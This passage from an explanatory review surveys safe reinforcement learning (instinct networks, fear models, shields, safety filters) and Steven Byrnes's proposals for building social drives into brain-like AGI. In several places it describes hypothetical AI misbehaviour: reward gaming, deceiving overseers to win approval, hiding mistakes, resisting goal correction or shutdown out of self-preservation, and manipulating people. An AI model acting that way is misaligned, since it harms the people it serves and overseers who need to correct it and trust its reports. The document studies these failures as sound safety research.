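| Plain reinforcement learning from random weights | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved pair with the instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct were just as safe, so the drop from 75.9 violations to 0.05 does not by itself show the instinct's benefit. But they were much worse at the task. Their average score of −11.3 was poor, since an agent that never moved would score about −12.7 (20 steps at a distance of 0.64), although scores varied a great deal between repetitions. An agent can easily avoid hazards by achieving very little, but the instinct let agents learn the task while staying safe.

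The comparison with plain reinforcement learning also gives the instinct an advantage, because the evolved agents came from many generations of ancestors that had entered the same four hazard zones, while the plain learner had no such history.

When Grbic and Risi removed the instinct from an evolved pair, violations rose to 8.6, still far below 75.9. When they kept the instinct and randomised the policy, violations rose to 33.4. Much of the safety therefore came from the policy's inherited starting point, which is an innate prior because lifetime learning can change it. The instinct had evolved alongside one policy and could not fully protect a different one. This is a problem for a robot that keeps learning for years, because its policy will drift from the one its instinct evolved with. A test with a single update cannot show how long the protection lasts.

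### Training the instinct on one task

Running a whole learning process inside every step of evolution takes a lot of computation. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replaced evolution with two rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning. They first trained a policy to reach a target on a map without hazards. They then froze that policy, added 24 hazards and trained an instinct network to keep the policy out of them. Because the policy was good at reaching the target but had not been trained to avoid hazards, it produced plenty of collisions for the instinct to learn from. Finally, they froze the instinct and paired it with a new, random policy learning a different task. Since this instinct has to work with policies it was not trained with, it also receives the policy's proposed action as an input. It outputs an action and a single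 number *m*, which serves the same purpose as *s*.

An instinct that blocked everything would be perfectly safe and useless. To prevent this, Grbic and Risi trained it with the reward

(1 − *hH*) × *m* × *r* × *D*

where *h* is 1 if the agent is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, *r* is the agent's progress towards the target, *H* sets how severely a collision counts, and *D* is a scaling factor. After a search they settled on *H* = 100 and *D* = 15. Take a step that brings the agent 0.01 closer to the target. If there is no hazard and the instinct leaves the policy alone (*m* = 1), the instinct earns 0.15. If it takes half the control for no reason, it earns only 0.075. If it leaves the policy alone and the agent enters a hazard, it gets (1 − 100) × 0.15 = −14.85. It does best by staying out of the way until a collision threatens.

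The formula has a flaw, at least as printed. If the agent enters a hazard while moving away from the target, *r* is negative, and the two negatives multiply to give the instinct a reward of +14.85. This case was probably rare, because the frozen policy nearly always heads for the target. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the terms instead of multiplying them. It uses a fixed penalty for any violation, whichever way the machine is moving, and a separate penalty for changing the requested action, which grows with the square of the change.

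The experiments ran in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks, where the agent can cross hazard zones but is penalized for each step inside one. In one new task, the agent had to press the correct button out of four, with eight hazards scattered at random. In the other, it had to get through a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target on the far side. Grbic and Risi compared the protected learner with a policy that started from random weights and with one already trained on the original task with hazards present.

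On the button task, the protected learner had a median of 608 collisions per training run across ten runs. Each run had roughly 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so this is about one collision per hundred episodes. The published figures for the original version of the task are about 200 collisions per episode for ordinary learners and 25 for learners trained under safety constraints. Grbic and Risi had modified the task, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The pre-trained policy collided less than the blank one and substantially more than the protected one. On the box task, its collisions rose sharply at the start of training. It had learned to avoid hazards, but nothing stopped the exploration noise from pushing it into them.

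Protected agents were slower and more careful. They scored slightly lower on the button task and may sometimes have got stuck when hazards lay between them and the button. On the box task, their median score was about the same as the other agents'. A larger *H* makes the instinct more conservative. Grbic and Risi concede that they cannot yet make the balance between safety and performance predictable.

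A blend of two actions can also be worse than either one. Suppose the canteen robot is heading for a pillar, its policy steers 0.08 to the left, and its instinct steers 0.08 to the right. Either action would avoid the pillar, but with *m* at 0.5 they cancel out and the robot drives straight into the pillar. A reflex that chooses one action or the other doesn't have this problem.

### Penalties and shields

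The instinct networks had two main predecessors, one of which only discourages dangerous actions while the other blocks them.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses forgetting in deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each available action. As such a network gets better at avoiding disasters, they become rare in its training data, and it gradually forgets that they carry a penalty. In a small game built to show this, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it collapsed into always moving uphill, and fell. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the network still forgets the penalty once falls become rare.

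Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent files the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The fear model learns from equal numbers of each to estimate *F*(*s*′), the probability that a catastrophe will follow state *s*′ within a set number of steps. The agent's estimate of an action's value then moves towards

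*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *λF*(*s*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, max *Q* is the best value available from the next state, and *λ* is the strength of the fear. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The size of the warning period mattered. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a warning of five steps came too late to save the pole, and one of 20 steps worked much better.

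Lipton and colleagues also prove that fear lowers the average reward by at most *λε* if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction *ε* of its time in dangerous states. With *λ* = 0.5, the value they used for Atari games, and *ε* = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With *λ* = 40, as on the hill, the same *ε* gives a limit of 0.8, which is a weak guarantee.

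Fear is closer to a drive than to an instinct. It makes some states unattractive, but the agent can still enter them if it expects enough in return. The agent learns what to fear during its lifetime, so only the mechanism is innate. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents with fear scored higher than ordinary agents but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agents were trading lives for points. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and died less often.

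*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield* that blocks the action instead. The shield is a program that designers compute in advance from explicit rules and a simplified model of the environment. The rules are written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in each second, and up to one litre flows out. The rules are that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

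Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the learner can keep obeying the rules afterwards, whatever the opponent does. It therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate, with no outflow, would add six litres. Below that level, the learner may choose freely unless the tank is about to run dry. LeCun's proposed guardrail objectives also set fixed limits on an agent's actions, but they act on its planning.

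Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield in Seaquest. It made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score did not suffer. The comparison with intrinsic fear is not entirely fair, since the rules did not cover the fish that also kill the player, and the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator. Still, blocking an action can guarantee that the agent obeys a rule, while a penalty can't. In a grid world and the water tank, agents also learned faster with a shield than without one.

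A learner protected by a shield may never learn to act safely on its own. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, designers can either punish the learner for proposing the unsafe action or give it whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second method, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy, because the shield replaces them before they do any harm. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop making them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. For example, violations by Grbic and Risi's agents rose from 0.05 to 8.6 when the instinct was removed. So a developer who copies only the policy into a new robot does not copy the safe behaviour.

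The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. If the valve lets in three litres a second, the tank can overflow even when the shield works as designed. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers seldom know exactly how the environment behaves. Their shields use a range of probabilities for each event and ensure that the agent obeys the rules with a chosen probability, even in the worst case within those ranges. Designers still have to get the ranges right, but they can estimate them from samples.

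### What caution costs

Researchers now usually call these reflexes *safety filters*, and they understand much better when a filter slows learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run.

A perfect safety filter keeps the agent inside the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in that set. The filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so whatever the agent tries while learning turns out safely. The filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so the agent can do at least as well as that policy. It can't do better, because every action it actually takes is safe.

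The proof assumes that the environment's dynamics and the definition of failure never change. It also assumes a perfect filter, which in practice nobody has for a complicated machine. Oh and colleagues report that exact methods for computing one stop being practical above six continuous dimensions, and their simulated car had more than 40, so they trained an approximate filter by reinforcement learning. They used it in two ways. One version simulated each proposed action, followed by emergency manoeuvres, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a stop. It had no violations over two tasks and five repetitions. The other version relied on a learned estimate of danger and had some violations, though fewer than either learner without a filter.

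Both filtered learners scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In a task that rewarded driving fast in a circle near a wall, the car with the simulating filter learned much faster, apparently because it wasted no time on crashes. So caution doesn't have to slow learning, and Grbic and Risi's agents probably learned slowly because their instinct interfered with safe actions. But the perfect record was possible only because the car was simulated, so the filter could test every action in a simulator that matched the car's world, and because a stationary car is always safe. A canteen robot may not be safe if it stops halfway through lifting a pot of soup.

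The few violations that the learned estimate missed could matter more in longer use. Oh and colleagues attribute them to approximation error. Because the filter limits what the policy does without changing what it is rewarded for, a policy that earns more by driving close to the wall will keep proposing to do so, and training may lead it to the places where the estimate is wrong.

Other recent work tries to make filters interfere less. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter with a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1 − *γ*) for leaving the safe region, where *γ* is the weight on future reward. With *γ* at 0.99, the penalty is 100. An extra term discourages large corrections. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise shields for replacing an unsafe action with a random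 safe one or a fixed fallback, as if all safe actions were equally useful. Their shield looks a few steps ahead and favours the safe action that serves the task. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. In *SAFTER* (2026), training takes account of how the filter alters each action, so the policy learns to work with it. These policies learned from fewer attempts and coped well when the layout of obstacles changed, both in simulation and in the real world. Uneven ground is left for future work, and so are moving obstacles, which are common in a canteen.

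### Hazards a reflex cannot recognise

Grbic and Risi assume that the same things are dangerous in every task. Their 2021 agents had a ring of 16 distance sensors that responded only to hazards. They gave buttons and targets separate sensors to make the new tasks harder for the policy, but the hazard sensors worked the same way throughout. The instinct therefore had to learn to steer around hazards but not to identify them, as an agent would have to do in a canteen, where nothing labels a pan as hot.

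Many recent filters work from camera images. They use a *world model*, a network that compresses the robot's observations into a short description and predicts how that description will change. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the standard design, which combines an estimate of how close the robot is to unavoidable failure with a fallback policy that steers it away. These two parts are close to the instinct network's two outputs. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested such a filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. When a human operator lifted the closed end of the bag too sharply, the filter took over and prevented the spill. This goes well beyond what shields could do in 2017, because it would be very hard to write a temporal logic rule for when sweets are about to fall out of a bag.

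A filter of this kind can react only to what the compressed description contains. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), one filter used a description that left out a block in the robot's way, although the block was visible in the images. The filter still met its overall limit on hazards, which hid the fact that it accepted a much larger share of the dangerous actions involving the block. Another filter, whose description was designed for safety, kept track of the block and, at one tested setting, rejected about half as many safe actions as the filters it was compared with. Better perception can apparently make a filter both safer and less restrictive, so the conflict between caution and learning is partly a perception problem.

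Training a safety reflex also requires mistakes to learn from. Grbic and Risi trained their instinct on collisions in a simulator, and they suggest doing this part of the training wherever mistakes are harmless. World models need examples of failure too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that when the data contain no cases of the robot entering a dangerous area, the model still generates futures in which the robot goes there, but these are unreliable. The missing examples are easy to collect when the failure is a spilled bag of sweets, but not when it is an injury to a person. A simulator helps with injuries only if it models them accurately.

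*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares its predictions with what happens and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This should help when a robot's surroundings change gradually, but the filter can respond only after it has made errors, and the first error may cause an accident. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses simulated diabetes treatment as its test case, warns against relying too heavily on shields whose models may fail under unmodelled disturbances.

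If the list of hazards changes, a fixed reflex will keep guarding against the old ones. *AnySafe* lets users show the filter an image of a situation to avoid while the robot is operating, without retraining it. The robot's own learning still can't alter the reflex, but people can, so the filter can limit the robot and still be corrected. Anyone who can supply an image can decide what counts as dangerous, so that access needs protecting.

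Designers also have to decide whether a reflex can override a person's commands. The filter saved the Skittles by overriding its human operator, which was right in that case. But the same arrangement could make a robot keep gripping a full pan to prevent a spill, even when someone whose hand is trapped underneath orders the robot to let go.

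## Innate drives that shape what an agent comes to want

Some researchers would rather shape what a robot wants than rely on a safety filter, which leaves its wants unchanged. They propose to build in drives from which they hope the agent will learn good behaviour, even for situations no designer thought of. This makes the agent somewhat less predictable, because the designers have to work out what it will learn from a drive.

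### Rewards that evolution finds

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures whose innate drives evolved. The creatures lived in a grid world with food and predators, and each had two neural networks. The action network determined the creature's moves, and learning changed it throughout the creature's life. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed from birth. When a move raised the score, learning made that move more likely. A creature inherited the weights of its evaluation network and the starting weights of its action network, so evolution shaped both what it found rewarding (an innate drive) and what it did at birth (an innate prior). Ackley and Littman didn't specify a goal for the creatures. Those that found food and escaped predators had offspring, and their evaluation networks spread. Populations that could both evolve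 and learn tended to outlast those that could do only one.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made the idea precise in 2009. They separate the designer's objective, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from, and define the best reward as

*r*\* = argmax over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from reward *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and the average covers all the environments the agent might be born into. Rewarding fitness directly often isn't the best option, because real agents have short lives and limited foresight. In one simulation, fitness depended only on how often an agent ate, but agents could not eat while thirsty. Agents ate more often when their reward also penalized thirst.

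The same thing could happen in the canteen. Suppose that delivering a plate takes ten correct actions in a row, the first three of which open the dishwasher, and that the robot starts by choosing at random among four actions at each step. If its only reward is one point per delivery, it will earn that point about once in a million (4¹⁰) tries. If opening the door also earns a small reward, it will earn that reward about once in 64 (4³) tries. After it has learned to open the door, it has to get only the other seven actions right by chance, which happens about once in 16,000 (4⁷) tries.

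The extra reward can also backfire if it is too large. With 0.1 points for opening the door, a delivery earns 1.1 points in ten actions, or 0.11 per action, while closing and reopening the door earns only 0.05 per action. With 0.3 points for the door, a delivery earns 0.13 per action and closing and reopening the door earns 0.15, so a robot that has mastered both will keep playing with the dishwasher door instead of making deliveries. A designer who tests only robots that are still learning won't notice the problem, because the same reward can help them learn the task.

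Designers could let simulated evolution find social drives too. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes warns that agents that evolve together in a simulation may acquire social instincts towards each other, and that nobody could predict whether those instincts would extend to people. He would rather find out how human drives work and build something similar into AI.

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

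Byrnes works on *brain-like AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that can do most of what people can do, and a brain-like one would learn in roughly the way a brain does. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone sets out Byrnes's model of the brain in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. It divides the brain into two parts:

- The *Learning Subsystem* consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, and then learns a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work.
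- The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate reflexes and the circuits that produce reward, and it changes little over a lifetime.

The Steering Subsystem does some sensory processing of its own. The superior colliculus, for example, can detect faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. This lets the brain reward a baby for attending to people from the start. On this model, the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

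Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals, which neuroscience can still teach them about. He cites several findings that fit the model. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

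These findings are good evidence that brains use many specialised training signals, some of which depend on what the animal has learned. They are much weaker evidence for Byrnes's account of human kindness, which relies on groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that nobody has yet identified. Marblestone himself says the details are far from validated, and warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. The model is also less relevant if AGI grows out of large language models, which developers do not train in this way, though Byrnes expects that AGI will not come from them.

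The model also leaves open how a fixed circuit can respond to concepts, such as "colleague", that the brain learns only later. The next section discusses this problem.

### Two ways to be confident in a machine

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. On the *controlled AGI* path, designers decide what the AGI should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. They then choose its rewards and inspect its internals to make sure it has that goal, and their confidence comes from knowing what it wants.

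On the *social-instinct AGI* path, designers work out which innate drives lead people to behave kindly, improve those drives where they can, and build them into the machine. They don't know exactly what goals the machine will form. Their confidence comes from understanding how those goals form and from knowing that a similar process has sometimes produced good people.

Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both paths. Nobody knows whether either is feasible, and they can be combined, for instance by giving a machine with a narrow task some social instincts in case it does something unforeseen. He has been more hopeful about social instincts, because kind people exist and nature has no example of a controlled AGI. Kind people are evidence that such drives can work in a human body and a human society, but not that they will work in an AGI running in a data centre.

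### Sympathy

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) traces much of human social life to one hypothesised circuit. The reward it produces depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is also thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| I see them as a friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to feel good about me |
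| I see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

*Sympathy reward* is pleasure when a friend or idol seems to feel good and displeasure when they seem to feel bad. It responds to how the other person seems to be doing, which may differ from how they are doing, and it also responds to the mere thought of a distant friend in trouble. Its strength depends on how important the person seems. A simple formula captures most of this:

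reward = *f* × *a* × *w*

where *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, *a* is how important the person seems, and *w* is how well they seem to be doing. If a close friend (*f* = 1, *a* = 0.8) is suffering (*w* = −5), the reward is −4. For a stranger who hardly seems to matter (*a* = 0.1) it is −0.5, and for an important enemy it is +4. (The formula is too smooth in one respect. Byrnes suspects that people behave in qualitatively different ways on either side of zero.)

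Sympathy can teach a learner to help its friends, and Byrnes thinks it also underlies much moral reasoning, because principles such as preventing suffering feel right when people think of them. But the learner can also stop the −4 from a friend's suffering by looking away. If helping takes 2 points of effort and ends the suffering, the learner finishes at −2, compared with 0 if it thinks about something else. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion. If that adds 3 points, helping scores +1 and beats looking away. Love may also contribute, as may anxiety, which draws attention back to a problem.

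Dehumanisation works in the same way. A person can escape the displeasure they feel at someone's suffering by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person, or as actually doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these. Each view brings relief, so people have a motive to find reasons to believe it. A machine with the same drive would have the same motive. For example, a canteen robot that found its customers' complaints unpleasant might learn to stop listening to them.

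Sympathy can also extend too far. Byrnes gives the examples of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's LaMDA chatbot, and of worrying about a teddy bear's welfare. Even well-aimed sympathy can give an agent some motive to override people's wishes, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. It also makes an agent easy to exploit, because anyone who can act distressed can steer it.

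### Approval

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) describes *approval reward* as pleasure when a friend or idol feels good about you or what you are doing, and displeasure when they feel bad about either. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes argues that it trains people to seek credit and avoid blame, which at its best amounts to a desire to help. In his account, it also trains them to seek to be liked and admired, and to follow the norms of the people they admire, which explains why a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds.

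Imagined approval is rewarding too, though less so than real approval, and it's always available. Byrnes guesses that many people turn their attention to how they look to others thousands of times a day. He thinks this is the source of pride and the reason people keep to their principles when nobody is watching. Imagined approval also shapes what people want to want. Someone whose friends admire reading will regard the urge to read as their true self and the urge to go for a walk as a distraction. If their friends admired walking instead, they would see the two urges the other way round.

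Approval reward can produce vices as readily as virtues. People lie to please others, pretend not to know about problems and compete for credit. They can also come to care deeply about almost anything the people around them care about. A canteen robot that wanted its manager's approval could learn to do good work or to hide broken plates, and the drive alone doesn't determine which.

A commenter on the post doubted that approval explains why people punish those who break norms. The commenter argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, that everyone learns to read such anger as a sign of what the angry person values, and that people can then win approval by showing anger. The commenter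 found this plausible but noted that Byrnes had yet to explain how someone comes to count as an enemy. The exchange shows that the theory is flexible enough to explain most social behaviour after the fact, which makes it a poor tool for predicting what a new kind of agent would do.

Rewarding a machine whenever it behaves well is not enough on its own to produce the same effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines pressing a reward button each time he notices a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them, and to be willing to deceive. Approval reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as to outside events, so a plan to cheat can feel shameful before anyone finds out.

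This matters most for correction. A robot that wants only clean tables has a reason to resist having its goal changed, because tables will stay dirty if it stops wanting to clean them. People, by contrast, are often happy for their values to change as they grow older. Byrnes attributes this to their wishes about their own values coming mostly from what their friends and idols would admire, which can include changing one's mind. If he is right, a machine with approval reward might accept correction that other machines would resist. But it would accept correction from those it admired, who may not be its supervisors.

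Language models already show some of this behaviour because they learn from human writing, but researchers dispute how deep it goes. Byrnes expects reinforcement-learning agents to have no approval reward unless programmers write it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Balancing the two

In 2026 Byrnes considered what would happen if designers gave a powerful machine both sympathy and approval reward. He expects sympathy alone to produce an agent that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and the most efficient way to achieve that might be to strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. He looks to approval reward to counter this, because it leads people to respect each other's wishes and to take pride in being honest and decent.

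The balance between drives depends on their strengths, which nobody knows how to set. Byrnes reasons that a very strong sympathy drive would override everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should work. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive. It also doesn't show that the range is wide, or that it stays the same as the machine becomes more capable.

Byrnes also considered whether decency depends on the risk of getting caught. A person who avoids lying for fear of shame has less to fear as they become cleverer and more powerful. A machine that wanted human admiration and had enough power could get it by manipulating people's brains. Byrnes tentatively concludes that pride in one's own character can survive a huge imbalance of power, since people do keep to principles even when others admire them less for it, but that such pride doesn't arise automatically.

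The source of the pride matters. Designers could pick someone for the machine to admire and let it acquire that person's values by seeking their approval. Byrnes suspects that it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react to how honest it seems. He prefers to start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. A machine that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire others who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. It could then tell people where they stand with advanced AI, even when the news was unwelcome.

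He prefers this plan to the alternatives, though he expects it to fail. It relies heavily on his own example, since he explains his scruples about honesty as growing out of curiosity in roughly this way. Many people enjoy understanding things and still lie, so the link from curiosity to honesty needs testing.

### Outside the human range

People's behaviour would be excellent evidence of how a machine would behave if the machine were human in every respect, but Byrnes is sure it won't be. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers may manage to copy only the most important of the brain's social circuits. It could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and he sees no clear link in people between intelligence and kindness. To predict what a particular machine will do, designers would therefore need a theory of how drives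 and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and no such theory exists. Until one does, kind people are evidence only that innate drives can produce kindness.

It is also unclear how far designers could improve on human drives. In Byrnes's model, compassion and schadenfreude depend on the same friend-or-enemy setting, so designers might set it permanently to "friend". But he thinks people empathise partly by briefly simulating another person's feelings, so a machine incapable of spite might misread spiteful people. Other social instincts may mix good and bad too thoroughly to separate.

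Byrnes expects competition to pressure developers to replace generous machines with ruthless, selfish ones, just as it would pressure them to loosen the restrictions on a controlled AGI. Better neuroscience won't remove that pressure and could add to it, because the knowledge developers need to make a machine more compassionate would also let them make it less so.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that an AGI's "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away over a lifetime of learning, or that the AGI could deliberately discard them. Minai gives the example of a robot waiter, which needs autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning to cope with a real restaurant. These same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. He also holds that the drives of any generally intelligent agent must rest on a few basic ones, notably self-preservation, which conflicts with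 letting people switch the agent off.

Minai concludes that people should settle for *bounded alignment*, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as they do with well-behaved people and trained animals. This standard may be sensible for one individual but too weak for a robot with many copies. If a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable once a day, and a thousand copies do so a thousand times a day. The copies may also all fail in the same situation, whereas people seldom all fail at once because they differ from one another.

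His argument shows that a capable agent could misbehave, but not that it would want to, and drives are supposed to determine what it wants. Whether good behaviour lasts depends on what learning can change. In Byrnes's model, learning can't change the Steering Subsystem, so a habit of kindness may fade, but the drive remains and can teach it again. Minai says that learning changes the drives themselves. Engineers can make a particular machine fit Byrnes's model by preventing its learning algorithm from changing its reward code. This protection lasts only while the machine can't edit its own code, and Byrnes concedes that software is easier to alter than a brain.

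### Could upbringing replace drives?

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that education is the best hope for making AGI safe. An AGI's behaviour would depend on what it had learned as well as on its design, so a proof about the design could not guarantee safety. But any practical AGI would have to start in a relatively harmless, baby-like state, which would give people the chance to teach it well. The point about proofs is a fair objection to anyone who expects the right innate drives to be enough to make an agent safe. The case for education assumes that the machine would stay harmless long enough to be taught, and that it would respond to teaching as a child does.

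Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 against the assumption that a kind upbringing would make a machine kind. Children raised by kind parents tend to become kind because evolution gave them a disposition to respond that way. A machine has no such disposition unless somebody builds it in, and Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build in unconditional kindness than kindness that depends on a loving home. A machine that wants only to make paperclips will still want only that, however kindly it is raised. Byrnes adds that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and that the animals have badly hurt some of those people.

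If plates are the canteen robot's only reward, a patient and generous trainer is just another part of its surroundings. The robot might learn that saying thank you gets the trainer to carry plates for it. It would then say thank you more often, but stop when the trainer left.

Upbringing needs drives to work on, so David Jilk and colleagues (2017) proposed using both. They would work out the human social instincts and build them into the machine before raising it in a loving human family. Byrnes largely agrees and thinks raising the machine in a family would probably work, but he doubts that it is practical. A machine that learned a thousand times faster than a person could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training required a thousand hours of live conversation, that alone would take six weeks, and developers who skipped it would pull ahead. Several copies could talk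 to different people at once and pool what they learned, which would help. Byrnes also suggests letting the machine watch videos at high speed, with labels marking which people deserve admiration. Nobody has shown that a machine could acquire a conscience this way, although children learn a great deal by watching.

Byrnes expects a machine that keeps learning to settle into whatever behaviour suits its drives and the world it works in, much as children often stop behaving as their parents taught them once they move far from home. He cites heredity studies, which he reads as showing that personality differences between adults of the same culture owe more to innate dispositions than to how their parents raised them. These studies compare people who all have roughly human instincts and mostly had ordinary childhoods, so they can't show what would happen to a learner without those instincts or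 with a very strange childhood. But childhood can have lasting effects, because extreme neglect does permanent damage and people from different cultures hold different values all their lives. Early training could also matter even if its effects would eventually fade, because a machine might do something irreversible while they lasted.

Other critics accept that people need some innate drives but think Byrnes assumes too many. One has argued that people start with curiosity, a drive for *empowerment* (the ability to influence what happens to them), and some innate circuitry for anger and empathy, and that they learn most of the rest. On this view, people seek status because it is useful, and they seek revenge because anger shapes their plans. Byrnes objects that people pursue revenge even when it wrecks everything else they care about, which they shouldn't do if revenge were a learned means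 to an end. The critic can answer that anger explains this too, so the example of revenge doesn't show which view is right.

Byrnes and the critic are closer than they first appear, because Byrnes doesn't believe in an innate drive for status either. He thinks the concept is too abstract for genes to specify, and explains status-seeking as a result of approval reward. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a view further from the critic's, that people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to picking up norms, complying with them and punishing those who break them. Even on this view, people have to learn what the norms are.

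If a few simple innate drives are enough, designers have less neuroscience to do, but more depends on what the machine experiences, which they will not control for long. Byrnes and his critic agree that a machine could be highly competent without any empathy. Designers could therefore leave empathy out, or get it wrong, and see no sign of the mistake in the machine's performance.

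## How a built-in drive can refer to something the agent has yet to learn

Sympathy and approval reward both respond to other people, so a machine with either drive must be able to tell when it is dealing with a person. Suppose the canteen robot's designers want it to like helping people, so they write code that rewards it whenever someone nearby is doing well. They have to write this code before training, when the robot's network has random weights and nothing in it represents a person. Training will probably produce some units that respond to people, but nobody knows in advance which ones. If unit 4,127 responds to people in one robot, it might respond to steam in another robot that started with different weights. Code that rewarded activity in that unit would make the first robot seek out people and the second seek out steam.

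The *grounding problem* is the difficulty of making a built-in drive refer to a concept that the agent will learn only later. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, describes the same problem in brains. When an acquaintance called Rita implies that he is stupid, his understanding of the remark is a pattern of firing in unlabelled neurons, yet that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because learning needs a signal that shows when the brain has got the answer right, and something has to produce that signal.

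Designers could instead connect the drive to a person detector they have already trained on labelled photographs. The drive would then depend on what that detector classifies as a person, which would stay the same while the robot's own understanding grew. Or they could wait until the robot had learned about people and then look for the concept in what it had learned, but the robot would have no drive to help anyone in the meantime.

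### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution could not have wired human values directly to human concepts. His argument has four premises:

1. People learn their concepts during their lives, in a cortex that probably starts out with random connections.
2. The genome therefore cannot predict which neurons will represent a concept such as death, or in what code.
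3. A circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to connect to those neurons and read that code.
4. The genome has to specify its circuits before the concept exists.

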